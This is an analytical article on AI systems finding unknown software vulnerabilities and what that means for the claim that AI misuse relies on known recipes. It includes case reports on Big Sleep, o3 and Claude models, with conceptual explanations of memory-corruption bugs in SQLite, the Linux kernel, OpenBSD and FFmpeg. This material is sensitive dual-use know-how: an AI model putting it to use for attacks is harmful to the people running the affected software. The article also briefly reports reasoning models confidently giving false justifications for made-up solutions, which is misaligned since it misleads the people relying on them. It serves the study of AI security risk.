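# AI discovery of unknown software vulnerabilities and the claim that misuse rests on known recipes

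## The claim that misuse rests on known recipes, and how new vulnerabilities test it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a computer program that lets an outsider make the program do things its security rules forbid. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities to get them repaired, while criminals and spies look for them to break in. Since late 2024, AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) have found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. These discoveries bear on the common argument that language models help wrongdoers mainly by giving them easy access to procedures somebody has already written down.

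In an invented example, a hotel's check-in program reserves memory for a guest's name, 20 characters long. The next slot holds a number that decides whether the guest's key card opens the staff door, where 0 means no and anything else means yes. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, so a guest who types a 21-letter name overwrites the 0 with the last letter, and the card now opens the staff door.

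The missing length check is the vulnerability. The 21-letter name is an exploit, which is any input or program that turns a vulnerability into an attack. The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the company that makes the program doesn't know about it. Once the company has published a repair (a patch), the vulnerability becomes an N-day, and burglars can still use it in every hotel that has not installed the update. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, call this a "one-day".

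A patient person could find this mistake by reading the code. Another method is fuzzing, in which an automated tester feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer could type millions of names into the hotel program and still miss the mistake, because a 21-letter name opens a door without crashing the program. Testers therefore add an oracle, an automatic check of whether a suspected vulnerability is real. For this sort of mistake, the oracle is usually a tool that raises an alarm when a program touches memory outside the space set aside for it. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes fuzzing and static analysis (examining code without running it) as methods that rely on brute force or rules of thumb and still need an expert to set them up and interpret the results.

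### Three versions of the claim

The claim that misuse rests on known recipes can mean at least three things. The strongest version, the recall-only claim, is that language models can only retrieve and adapt what people have already documented. The more cautious sufficiency claim is that access to known procedures is enough to give wrongdoers serious uplift, whether or not models can plan or invent. (Uplift is the harm a person can do with AI help beyond what they could do with other available means.) The predominance claim is that most of the uplift AI gives in practice comes from known procedures.

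The recall-only claim tends to reassure people, because a model that can only repeat published material adds little to it, while the sufficiency claim tends to alarm them, because that material is already dangerous enough. A person can consistently hold both claims, which is one reason arguments about "just regurgitating the internet" continue without being settled.

A single new vulnerability can refute the recall-only claim, because the claim covers everything models do, but not every new vulnerability will serve as a counterexample. Suppose a model reads the hotel's code and reports the missing length check. No document described this vulnerability, so the model did not look it up. A defender of the claim can reply that textbooks are full of missing length checks and that the model merely adapted one. Whether that reply works depends on what counts as adapting. If applying any known idea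 to any new material counts, no discovery could ever refute the claim. But then the claim is no longer reassuring, because the burglar gets a working zero-day either way.

Discoveries of new vulnerabilities by AI models cannot refute the sufficiency claim, because showing that models can go beyond documented procedures does not show that those procedures are insufficient for serious harm. Refuting the claim would take an experiment in which people given only the documented procedures turn out to be unable to do serious harm. Discoveries can still make the claim a worse guide to policy, since a filter that withholds known exploits does not stop a model that can find its own.

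For the predominance claim, a discovery shows only that new attacks could account for some of the uplift. Whether they do depends on attackers, who may have little reason to abandon known attacks if many hotels never install updates. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, thinks attackers will change their methods. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), he argues that a shortage of attention from elite researchers has protected most of the world's software. They spent months learning how browsers draw fonts, because browsers are valuable targets, but none spent even a week on routers or printers. He expects AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) to end that shortage. Only records of real attacks can confirm his forecast.

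Those records can also hide the role of AI discovery. Suppose an AI system finds a zero-day, the software's maker patches it and publishes a notice, and a criminal uses the flaw next month on a hotel that has not updated. The criminal used a known recipe, and a tally would count it that way, although the recipe would not have existed without the AI discovery.

Few people hold any of the three versions without qualification. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) comes close to the recall-only version. It argues that models trained on existing threats are poor at "inventing" exploits unlike those they have seen, except by brute-force search. It dismisses that method as impractical and easy for existing defences to spot, and concludes that advanced open models add little risk in cybersecurity.

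Happe and Cito come closer to claiming sufficiency. They study penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a client's systems with permission. They argue that much of this work is pattern matching, which requires no deep reasoning and which language models are widely agreed to do well. For example, over 90% of the Fortune Global 1000 use the same Microsoft product to manage logins, so testers see the same bad settings repeatedly. Happe and Cito offer this argument as speculation, backed by interviews with practitioners and one author's 13 years in the job, and they explicitly exclude researchers who hunt for new vulnerabilities. They also supply some evidence for predominance. In the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by mid-2025, they saw attackers using models to speed up their work, but none using them to create new methods of attack. These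 reports contain only what the companies noticed and chose to publish.

### Approximate retrieval

The best-developed theory behind the recall-only claim comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University. He was not writing about crime, and came closest in a footnote joking that anyone facing a rogue GPT-4 could stymie it with a simple planning problem.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly the record it stored, a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from probabilities, so it is not guaranteed to reproduce even a text it has seen, and it mixes pieces of different texts. The mixing produces answers that look new, but on his account it does not produce reasoning, which would require some way of establishing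 that the answer is correct.

His evidence came from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a planner has to restack blocks into a given arrangement. His group replaced the names of the objects and actions with misleading ones and left the logic unchanged. Renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning programs, but it made language models fail almost completely. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 plain puzzles and 1 of 600 renamed ones, while Claude 3 Opus went from 356 to 0. The models' performance depended heavily on the familiar words.

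The LLM-Modulo design in that paper's title is a way to get good work out of such a system anyway. The model guesses a plan, and outside critics check it, some for correctness and some for style. The plan goes to the user if every correctness critic approves it. Otherwise, a controller collects the critics' feedback, which can range from a bare "try again" to a full list of errors, and sends it back to the model as its next prompt. Any plan that reaches the user is therefore correct by the critics' standard, but the model may never guess one that passes. With a plan-checking program as critic, success on plain Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but on the renamed version it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely guessed anything plausible.

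The critics have to be separate from the model. When the group had GPT-4 judge its own answers to graph-colouring puzzles, the results got worse because it passed over correct answers it had produced by chance.

Vulnerability hunting fits this design very well, with the oracle as critic. Given a reliable oracle and enough tries, a model that only retrieves can still find a vulnerability that nobody knew about. So even if Kambhampati was entirely right in 2024, the claim that models only recall applied at most to the model by itself. It was never safe to extend that claim to the model plus its oracle, which is what an attacker would run.

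Later models partly passed the renaming test. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) tested the first "reasoning models", which produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587 of 600 plain puzzles and 317 of 600 renamed ones. DeepSeek's R1 solved 582 and 256. Both models still struggled with larger puzzles, and when a puzzle had no solution, they confidently invented one and gave a false justification for it. Kambhampati and colleagues called these models "better generators" and wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether they had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

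The 2025 account attributes the improvement to training that compiles reasoning into retrieval. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks the ones that end in a correct answer, and training makes attempts like those more likely, so the model later needs fewer tries. This may well be right, but it weakens the recall-only claim. In the 2024 account, the model's memory held what people had written. In the 2025 account, it also holds routes to solutions that the model generated and a checker selected, which no person ever wrote down, so retrieving a recipe no longer implies that the recipe was public.

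In July 2026, Kambhampati still held to approximate retrieval as a working hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He places the models between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer to pattern matching. He does not deny their results, including an OpenAI model's solution of a famous open problem in geometry that May, and he expects models to do best in fields like code, where a checker can verify answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would and that earlier findings against AI reasoning came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete. OpenAI sells the models and does not release their raw intermediate text, so outsiders cannot easily settle whether they reason.

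### Marginal risk

It is possible to play down new attacks without any theory of how models work, by looking at what a wrongdoer gains over the alternatives. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this the centre of their analysis of open models, meaning those whose trained weights anyone can download. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. As a subtraction:

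*marginal risk = risk with open models − risk with the closed models and older tools that people already have*

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists the six steps of a framework by Kapoor and colleagues. An analyst identifies the threat, assesses the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions. The framework sets no threshold for passing. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven kinds of misuse, they found that most past studies had not clearly assessed the added risk.

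They did reach a conclusion about automated vulnerability detection, judging its marginal risk low based on experience with past waves of digital technology. They made that judgement in February 2024, before the discoveries central to this topic, and expected the risk to change as models and defences changed.

The conclusion that open models pose low marginal risk can be mistaken for a conclusion that AI provides little uplift. If a closed model offers the same help to anyone with an account, an open model adds little, even if both offer far more help than was available before them.

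The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is public information, any unreported vulnerability a model finds counts entirely as added capability, because no search engine could have returned it. The model's contribution is less clear when the baseline is public tools, because anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers also find zero-days. A fair comparison would measure how many serious vulnerabilities the same person finds with a model and with a fuzzer, given the same budget and skill. The argument from known recipes nearly always uses public information as the baseline, which is the wrong choice for software.

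### Three explanations for a find

A model that finds a real, unreported vulnerability may have done so, for example, by pattern recall, which means recognising a kind of error it has seen in training. In the hotel program, it spots a name going into a fixed space with no length check, as in many published examples. It may instead have used guided search, where the discovery comes mostly from making many attempts, which the model steers and an oracle filters. In the hotel program, the system tries thousands of odd names, and one of them sets off the memory alarm.

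The remaining possibility is fresh inference, in which the model works out a consequence of this particular code that no known example supplies. Suppose the programmer did remember the length check, but after the check, another part of the program adds a star to the name of every guest on their tenth visit. A regular with a 20-letter name then gets the staff door. Each part is harmless on its own, so finding the flaw requires considering them together.

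The text a model writes while it works is weak evidence for telling these explanations apart. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. It also reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" in leading open models had minimal effect on the answer. A log that appears to show careful investigation may therefore have little to do with how the model found the vulnerability. It is safer to look at what each explanation predicts.

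| | Pattern recall | Guided search | Fresh inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a find | Low: a few passes over the code | High, and mostly spent on failures | Long work on one piece of code, but few attempts |
| Kinds of error | Those with many published examples | Those the oracle can detect, familiar or not | Those that depend on how this one program fits together |
| A starting hint | Helps a lot, because it supplies the pattern | Narrows the search, but extra attempts can replace it | Matters little |
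| A better model | Gains where training covers more examples, little elsewhere | Finds the same errors in fewer attempts | Finds errors that an older model misses at any budget |

The row on kinds of error depends on which errors the oracle can detect. A memory checker raises no alarm if the hotel program gives a staff key to anyone who ticks a box marked "night manager". If a system finds a mistake of that sort, search against a memory checker cannot explain the discovery, though search against some other check still could.

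Hints are hard to interpret because developers have good practical reasons to give them. For instance, when Google Project Zero's Big Sleep agent found its first real vulnerability, the team had started it from recent code changes, reasoning that a known bug nearby removes much of the ambiguity. Success with a hint fits all three explanations. Success without a hint, or failure once the hint is removed, is better evidence for choosing between them.

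Better models should find more vulnerabilities under every explanation, so improvement alone is weak evidence for any one of them. A more informative test is whether an older model catches up when given a much larger budget. If it does, the newer model's advantage came mainly from search.

A single find often involves more than one of these explanations. Ptacek describes the work as matching code against known classes of bug, then solving for whether an attacker can reach the flaw and use it. Recognising the missing length check is the matching part. Showing that a stranger's typed name reaches that line without passing another check requires tracing this particular program. He adds that an agent never gets bored. Willison (2026), linking to Ptacek's post, summarised the reasons as baked-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. A security researcher's post, *In the last 3-4 months,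 AI models have made an immense jump*, describes a pipeline in which a model reviews the code, works out which inputs reach a suspicious spot, varies those inputs as a fuzzer would, and then gets past any remaining defences.

One of Ptacek's examples seems to conflict with Kambhampati's warning about self-checking. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Ptacek that he runs the same short prompt over every file of a project, each time with a different file as the starting point, and then gives the reports back to Claude to verify. Ptacek puts the pipeline's success rate at almost 100%. Perhaps newer models have become good judges of their own work, or perhaps the second pass runs the exploit, in which case the check comes from outside the model. Ptacek does not say which, and his source works for the company that makes the model.

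### Degrees of novelty

Vulnerabilities can be new to different degrees. Nobody had reported the hotel's missing length check, but it would be an instance of a class that everybody in the field knows. Most unreported vulnerabilities probably belong to known classes too.

A new combination of known techniques goes a step further. Ptacek recalls an attack from about a dozen years ago on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Rails would accept input in a data format called YAML if a request specified it. The YAML code would then create any kind of internal object the input called for, and an attacker could use the start-up code of those objects to make the server run commands of the attacker's choosing. The attack combined these three subtle details and disrupted the whole Rails community for weeks.

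The top level is a new class of vulnerability or a new technique, which changes what people look for afterwards. Ptacek remembers hackers in the 1990s huddled around terminals trying to work out the first stack overflow exploits, in which overlong input spills over neighbouring memory. That took real invention then, but stack overflows are now the first thing anyone checks for. The hotel example descends from that work.

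These degrees are separate from how the model found the vulnerability. The loyalty star takes some inference to find, but the result is another name too long for its slot. Blind search could also find something that belongs to no known class, and the searcher might not notice.

How strongly a discovery counts against the recall-only claim depends on how new it is. A new instance of a known class refutes the strict version, which says models can only reproduce vulnerabilities and exploits that somebody has already published. It is consistent with a looser version, which says models apply known classes to new code. A new combination makes the looser version harder to defend, since almost any invention looks like a combination once somebody has explained it. A new class of vulnerability would refute the looser version too.

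The harm a vulnerability causes does not rise with its novelty. In Ptacek's experience, the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones. A hospital can lose its records to a missing length check, a flaw described in textbooks.

The strongest reservation in his post comes from the person he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows. This researcher agrees that agents will generate working zero-days in more or less everything, but considers them "variations on well-documented themes". The researcher points out that many techniques are undocumented and known only to a few specialists, and nobody yet knows whether agents can work these out for themselves. If an agent did, the technique wouldn't be new to the specialists, but it would still count against the recall-only claim because the model had no document to recall.

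## Case reports of individual vulnerabilities found by AI

A case report describes how one AI system found one vulnerability. A few reports include enough of the working log that readers can follow the search in order and judge whether each step is evidence for or against pattern recall, guided search or fresh inference.

### Big Sleep's first find

Google Project Zero published a log of this kind for the vulnerability that its Big Sleep agent found in October 2024 in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model.

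SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0. When a query refers to the built-in row number instead of a column, SQLite uses −1 as the column number, which the function seriesBestIndex did not handle correctly. The function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a short list, so −1 became −2 and the program wrote to memory before the start of the list. This corrupted an address that the program used a moment later, and an attacker could probably have exploited the flaw.

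The team had used Big Sleep for variant analysis, which starts from an error that has already been fixed and looks for similar ones elsewhere. Attackers kept exploiting variants of patched vulnerabilities, so fuzzers were evidently missing them. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain.

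In the successful run, the starting change was large and only loosely related to the error, so the agent did not have the pattern to match that a close variant would have provided. But the change led the agent to the relevant code, which plans queries on virtual tables (tables that a program computes on demand instead of storing). The change therefore seems to have been the starting point for a guided search.

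The agent then guessed that the new code might mishandle conditions in a query's WHERE clause, which selects rows. It named two functions to examine, but neither was the faulty one. The team calls the agent "quite vague" about what it was trying to trigger. An agent that had already worked out the flaw from the code would have named the right function, so this step is evidence against fresh inference.

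Next, the agent adapted the test that came with the change and ran it. The test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent read the error message, searched the code for built-in virtual tables, and chose generate_series, which produces a list of numbers. Trying something, reading the result and trying again is also guided search, although the repair took some competence.

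In other runs, the model used generate_series without searching for it first. The researchers attributed this to prior knowledge and admitted that the model seemed to know SQLite much better than they did. The model was recalling how a product works, as a tester who had used SQLite for years would, whereas the recall-only claim requires recall of a documented attack.

The new query reached seriesBestIndex, and the program stopped at an assertion, a line that SQLite's programmers had written to halt test versions whenever the column number fell outside the expected range. Release versions leave such lines out. The assertion served as the oracle, and it was unusually helpful because the programmers had written into it the exact assumption that the query broke. The bug was slightly different from the one the agent had been looking for.

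The agent explained the error well only after the crash. It identified the −1, worked out that a condition on the row number would produce it, and wrote a one-line query to show this. The explanation required reasoning about this particular code, but the crash message had just given it the function name and the failed condition. Overall, the log shows a guided search by a system that knew the product well.

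If the error was found mainly by search, a fuzzer should have been able to find it too. Existing fuzzing set-ups had missed it for mundane reasons. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, tested SQLite without generate_series. Another set-up used an older copy of the function that predated the error. A third set-up tested the right program, but apparently few people used that set-up.

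The team therefore tried fuzzing the right program with AFL, a popular fuzzer. They checked that the sample inputs contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid", then ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on a single processor core, but it found nothing. They then made the task easier, for example by adding the words to the fuzzer's dictionary, and concluded that AFL would find the error quickly only if it started from an input very close to one that crashes the program. AFL uses code coverage to guide its search, keeping inputs that reach new lines, but here the program could run the faulty line thousands of times without trouble as long as the number it received was not −1.

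This was a modest test, because industrial fuzzing runs for far longer than six days on one core and AFL is poorly suited to database queries. Most of its random changes produce nonsense that SQLite rejects. The team acknowledged these limits and said that a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as the AI at finding vulnerabilities. Developers have little reason to admit this unless they believe it, so it deserves weight as a description of how AI compared with fuzzing in late 2024. SQLite's maintainers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

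### A vulnerability that attackers already knew

In July 2025, Google announced that it had found another vulnerability in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965. It was a zero-day that attackers knew about but the maintainers did not. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that Google had combined intelligence about the attackers with Big Sleep to locate the flaw, and had reported it before anyone could exploit it. She believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack of this kind.

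The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* quotes the maintainers' description of the flaw, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it and the program then reads past the end of a list. An attacker first needs a way to send their own commands to SQLite. Google called the flaw critical, although its score of 7.2 out of 10 rates as "high" on the usual severity scale.

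It is unclear how much the model contributed to this find. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the official record, names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Joyce says a human would otherwise have had to pore over two versions of the source code, which suggests that the team already knew roughly where to look. She does not say what the intelligence contained. If it pointed to a particular change, the model had a much stronger hint than in October 2024.

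Google's claim to have stopped the attack may also need qualification. A post in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links the same fix to an SQLite flaw that a June Android security bulletin lists as exploited in real attacks. The writer only guesses that the two flaws are the same or closely related. If so, attackers did make some use of the flaw, perhaps on phones without the fix.

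Big Sleep's later finds are more numerous, but there is less public detail about each. Google announced a first batch of 20 in August 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* mentions the image editor ImageMagick and the video library FFmpeg among the affected programs. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the agent found and reproduced the bugs without human intervention in a large-scale run, and Google withheld the details because the maintainers had not yet fixed them. That November, Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser, according to a news item listed in CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-6965*.

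Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025, and that by mid-2026 it was running every 24 hours on changes to Chrome's code, together with another AI tool, CodeMender. Google says this checking kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser in May 2026.

Chrome's best-known AI find came from a different system, which Google built around Gemini in early 2026. It found a 13-year-old flaw, identified by SecurityWeek as CVE-2026-3545, that could let a web page's compromised process trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer. The Chrome team later gave the system a knowledge base of every catalogued Chrome vulnerability and the complete history of the code, so that the models could draw on more than their training data. This makes variant analysis a permanent part of the system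 and strengthens pattern recall, because the models can look up past flaws instead of having to remember them.

The same team still finds fuzzing especially effective for bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact. Fuzzers do not reason about code, so finding such a bug is not sure evidence of new reasoning.

### One hundred runs on the Linux kernel

Sean Heelan, a vulnerability researcher, used a much simpler setup than Big Sleep. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he gave OpenAI's o3 model source code and a prompt, with no tools and no way to run anything. The code came from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network.

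He first measured how often o3 could find a known vulnerability that he had discovered by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. In the hotel from earlier, the desk empties a departing guest's locker and assigns it to somebody else, but a porter still has a note telling him to put the first guest's bag in it, so the new guest gets the bag.

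Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free errors, described what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and urged the model to report nothing rather than a false alarm. He had not tested whether this wording helped, and compared his prompt to "saying a prayer". He selected about 3,300 lines of code using a rule that an automated system could also follow, and ran the same query 100 times.

The model found the known error in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and reported a false one in 28. These figures add up to 102 rather than 100, so at least one must be slightly wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the error in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. These counts are too small to rank the models with much confidence. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 13% chance of missing the error in all 100 runs, so Sonnet 3.5 may have needed more attempts.

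Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles. The model found the known error in only one of 100 runs. If the true rate were 1%, 100 runs would miss the error entirely about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). But another report described a similar error that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user off.

The protocol allows two connections to share one session. When one connection logs off, ksmbd waits for that connection's unfinished work and then discards the record of the user, without checking whether the other connection is still using it.

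Some of this looks like pattern recall and guided search. Heelan named the type of error in advance, chose the code, ran the model 100 times, and read the reports himself to judge which were correct. He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. A reader commenting on the post was not surprised that the new error closely resembled the known one. The two are similar, since both involve discarding the same record too early, but the model was being tested on whether it could find the known error and had not been given it as an example.

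o3's description of the error is better evidence of inference than anything in the SQLite log. No crash had led o3 to the faulty line. To explain how two connections could collide, it had to combine three facts about the program: connections can share a session, the log-off code waits for only one of them, and nothing protects the user record in the meantime.

Heelan also learned that his own proposed fix for the known vulnerability was inadequate. He had suggested erasing the reference to the record immediately after discarding the record. The log-off code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the reference between the two steps. Heelan had exploited the same property of ksmbd in an earlier bug but did not think of it this time. When he reread o3's reports on the known vulnerability, he found that some repeated his mistake and others identified the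 fix as inadequate.

On the same code, the same model sometimes made the inference and sometimes missed it. Heelan told sceptical readers that he makes no claim about human-like reasoning. He finds it more useful to treat a language model as something like a fuzzer, drawing samples from it and filtering them. If each sample has some chance of containing a correct inference, guided search and fresh inference are two parts of one process, and it matters less which of them found the bug. The official entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), links to the fixes in the Linux kernel, so at least the vulnerability's existence does not depend on Heelan's word.

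### Claude Opus 4.6 and three open-source programs

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*, which describes three vulnerabilities found by the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model. They gave the model a virtual computer containing the latest version of each project and ordinary analysis tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. They focused on memory errors because crashes and memory checkers make them easy to confirm.

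The first program was GhostScript, which processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither produced anything significant. It then searched the project's commit history and found a change that had fixed a security problem. Claude examined the fix, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one that lacked the fix. It then built a file that crashed GhostScript to show that the flaw was real.

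Like Big Sleep's find, this is variant analysis. Google's researchers chose the method and prepared the starting points for Big Sleep, whereas Claude arrived at the method after other approaches had failed. That choice is mildly impressive, though any experienced researcher knows the method. The find itself supports the pattern-recall explanation, and the pattern came from the project's own history.

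Claude also tried fuzzing and reading the code of OpenSC, a program for working with smart cards, and neither worked. It then searched for functions that often cause vulnerabilities and found several uses in a row of strcat, a C function that joins one piece of text to another without checking whether the result fits in the space available. According to Carlini and colleagues, existing fuzzers had rarely reached the line because so many conditions had to hold first, but Claude could go straight to the suspicious code.

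An ordinary text search can find the word "strcat" without a language model, and some developers doubted that the find was important. Two weeks later, Joe Malcolm (2026) pointed out on an open-source security mailing list that none of the three finds appeared to have a CVE number and that two of the fixes had not reached a release. Eli Schwartz's reply, *Re: OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (2026), quoted a remark attached to OpenSC's fix that called strcat "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Schwartz took this to mean that the maintainers thought the change was pointless and made it to stop the reports.

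That is one list member's reading of one remark. The remark is equally consistent with a real overflow, since strcat attracts CVEs partly because it causes vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it validated every bug before reporting it. Anthropic and Schwartz disagree about whether the pattern Claude recognised was dangerous here. This has limited bearing on the present question, because the pattern was familiar and recognising it did not involve much inference in either case.

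The programmers of CGIF, a library for GIF images, had assumed that compressing an image always makes the data smaller, and they reserved memory on that basis. GIF uses a compression method called LZW, which builds a dictionary as it goes. Given the letters ABABABA, LZW writes codes for A and B and adds the pair AB to its dictionary. When AB comes up again, it writes a single code for the pair and adds ABA. It then writes a single code for the last three letters, so the seven letters take four codes.

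If the data seldom repeats, LZW's dictionary fills up with entries that save no space. When it is full, LZW inserts a special "clear" code to start a new dictionary, and these extra codes can make the compressed version longer than the original. CGIF writes the excess into neighbouring memory.

Claude saw this and constructed an image that triggered it. Carlini and colleagues write that they were more surprised by how Claude proved the bug than by how it found it. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF and take every branch but still miss the error, because the trigger is a particular long sequence of operations and no single line is at fault.

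Of the vulnerabilities Opus found, the one in CGIF is the hardest to explain by pattern recall. Recall could account for part of the discovery, since Claude surely met in training the textbook proof that no lossless compression method can shrink every input. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight cannot shrink without colliding with another. But the proof establishes only that an input that won't shrink exists. Claude had to notice that CGIF assumed there was none, then work out an input that would overfill the library's memory, a step for which it had no published example.

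### The contradiction in OpenBSD

Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it released only to selected organisations. The most intricate example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

The set-up was close to the one Carlini described to Ptacek, with a short prompt and a different starting file for each run. Here the model first rated each of the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the team began with the highest-rated files. In a typical run, the model alternated between reading the code and running the program to check whether a suspected bug was real.

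According to Carlini and colleagues, an external tool called Address Sanitizer checks whether memory errors are real, and the reviewing model in the second pass mainly removes bugs that are real but trivial. This makes the arrangement closer to Kambhampati's design, which uses an external critic, than Ptacek's account suggested.

The OpenBSD error is in its handling of TCP, the rules computers use to send data reliably. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver reports which bytes have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has accepted reports with gaps. If the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the sender keeps a list of holes with one entry, bytes 11 to 14.

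When a new report comes in, OpenBSD goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole that the report fills. If the report reveals a gap further on, it adds a hole to the end of the list. Before doing this, it checks that the reported range ends within the data it has sent, but not where the range starts. This is normally harmless, because a report of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10.

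The other mistake occurs when the program adds a hole. It attaches the new hole to the last one on the list, but if the same report has just deleted the only hole, there is nothing to attach it to. The program then writes to an address that doesn't exist, and the machine crashes.

This should be impossible with ordinary numbers. To delete the hole, the report has to start at or before the beginning of the hole. To reveal a new gap, it has to start after the highest byte the receiver has acknowledged so far, which is past the beginning of the hole.

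TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits, so they start again from zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide whether one number comes before another, OpenBSD subtracts the second from the first and checks whether the result is negative.

The same problem can occur with hours on a clock. Suppose a computer stores the difference between two hours as a number from −6 to 5, adding or subtracting 12 when the result falls outside that range. A negative difference means the first hour comes before the second. For 9 and 2, the difference is 9 − 2 = 7, which becomes −5, so 9 counts as before 2. For 5 and 9, the difference is 5 − 9 = −4, so 5 counts as before 9. The computer therefore places 9 before 2 and after 5, even though 2 is before 5.

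The rule works as long as the numbers lie within half a circle of each other, as real TCP numbers always do. Because OpenBSD doesn't check the start of the range, an outsider can supply a number that lies farther away. Both conditions then hold at once, so OpenBSD deletes its only hole and then tries to attach a new one when there is no hole left to attach it to.

This vulnerability resembles the loyalty star in the hotel program, but it has three parts instead of two: the unchecked start, the missing case in the list, and the comparison that fails at long distances. Programmers know each kind of mistake well, but how the three combine depends on the structure of this particular program, as fresh inference predicts.

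Random testing would have had difficulty finding this bug. On the clock, four of the twelve hours (8, 9, 10 and 11) are both before 2 and after 5. But in OpenBSD, the two reference points lie close together on a circle of 4.3 billion numbers, so only a tiny fraction of starting values would satisfy both conditions. Even those values would trigger the bug only if the list contained exactly one hole.

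The OpenBSD finding is not a clear case of inference, for two reasons. First, Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs, and they say the low cost of the successful one makes sense only in hindsight. Second, their account does not include a log like the one Project Zero published. They explain the two mistakes in logical order, and the model may have worked in that order, but it could also run the system and watch it fail. In the SQLite case, the clear explanation came after the crash, and a summary written afterwards would have hidden that.

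### Two errors with −1

Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, which decodes video. Like Big Sleep's first find, the error depends on a special value of −1. One of FFmpeg's most popular formats, H.264, divides each picture into regions called slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a small block of pixels, it sometimes has to check whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number for every position.

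Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with −1 to mean "no slice here". The entries have 16 bits and cannot be negative, so −1 becomes 65,535, the largest number that fits. The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg does not limit how high it can go. Real video uses a handful of slices per picture, but somebody could construct a picture with enough slices for one to be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

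The SQLite code treated a special value, which programmers call a sentinel, as an ordinary number. In FFmpeg the reverse happened, and an ordinary number grew until it matched the sentinel. Confusion about sentinels is a familiar source of bugs, so pattern recall is a reasonable explanation for noticing either one. For example, a reader who knows about sentinels and sees −1 next to a 16-bit table would ask what happens at the top of the range.

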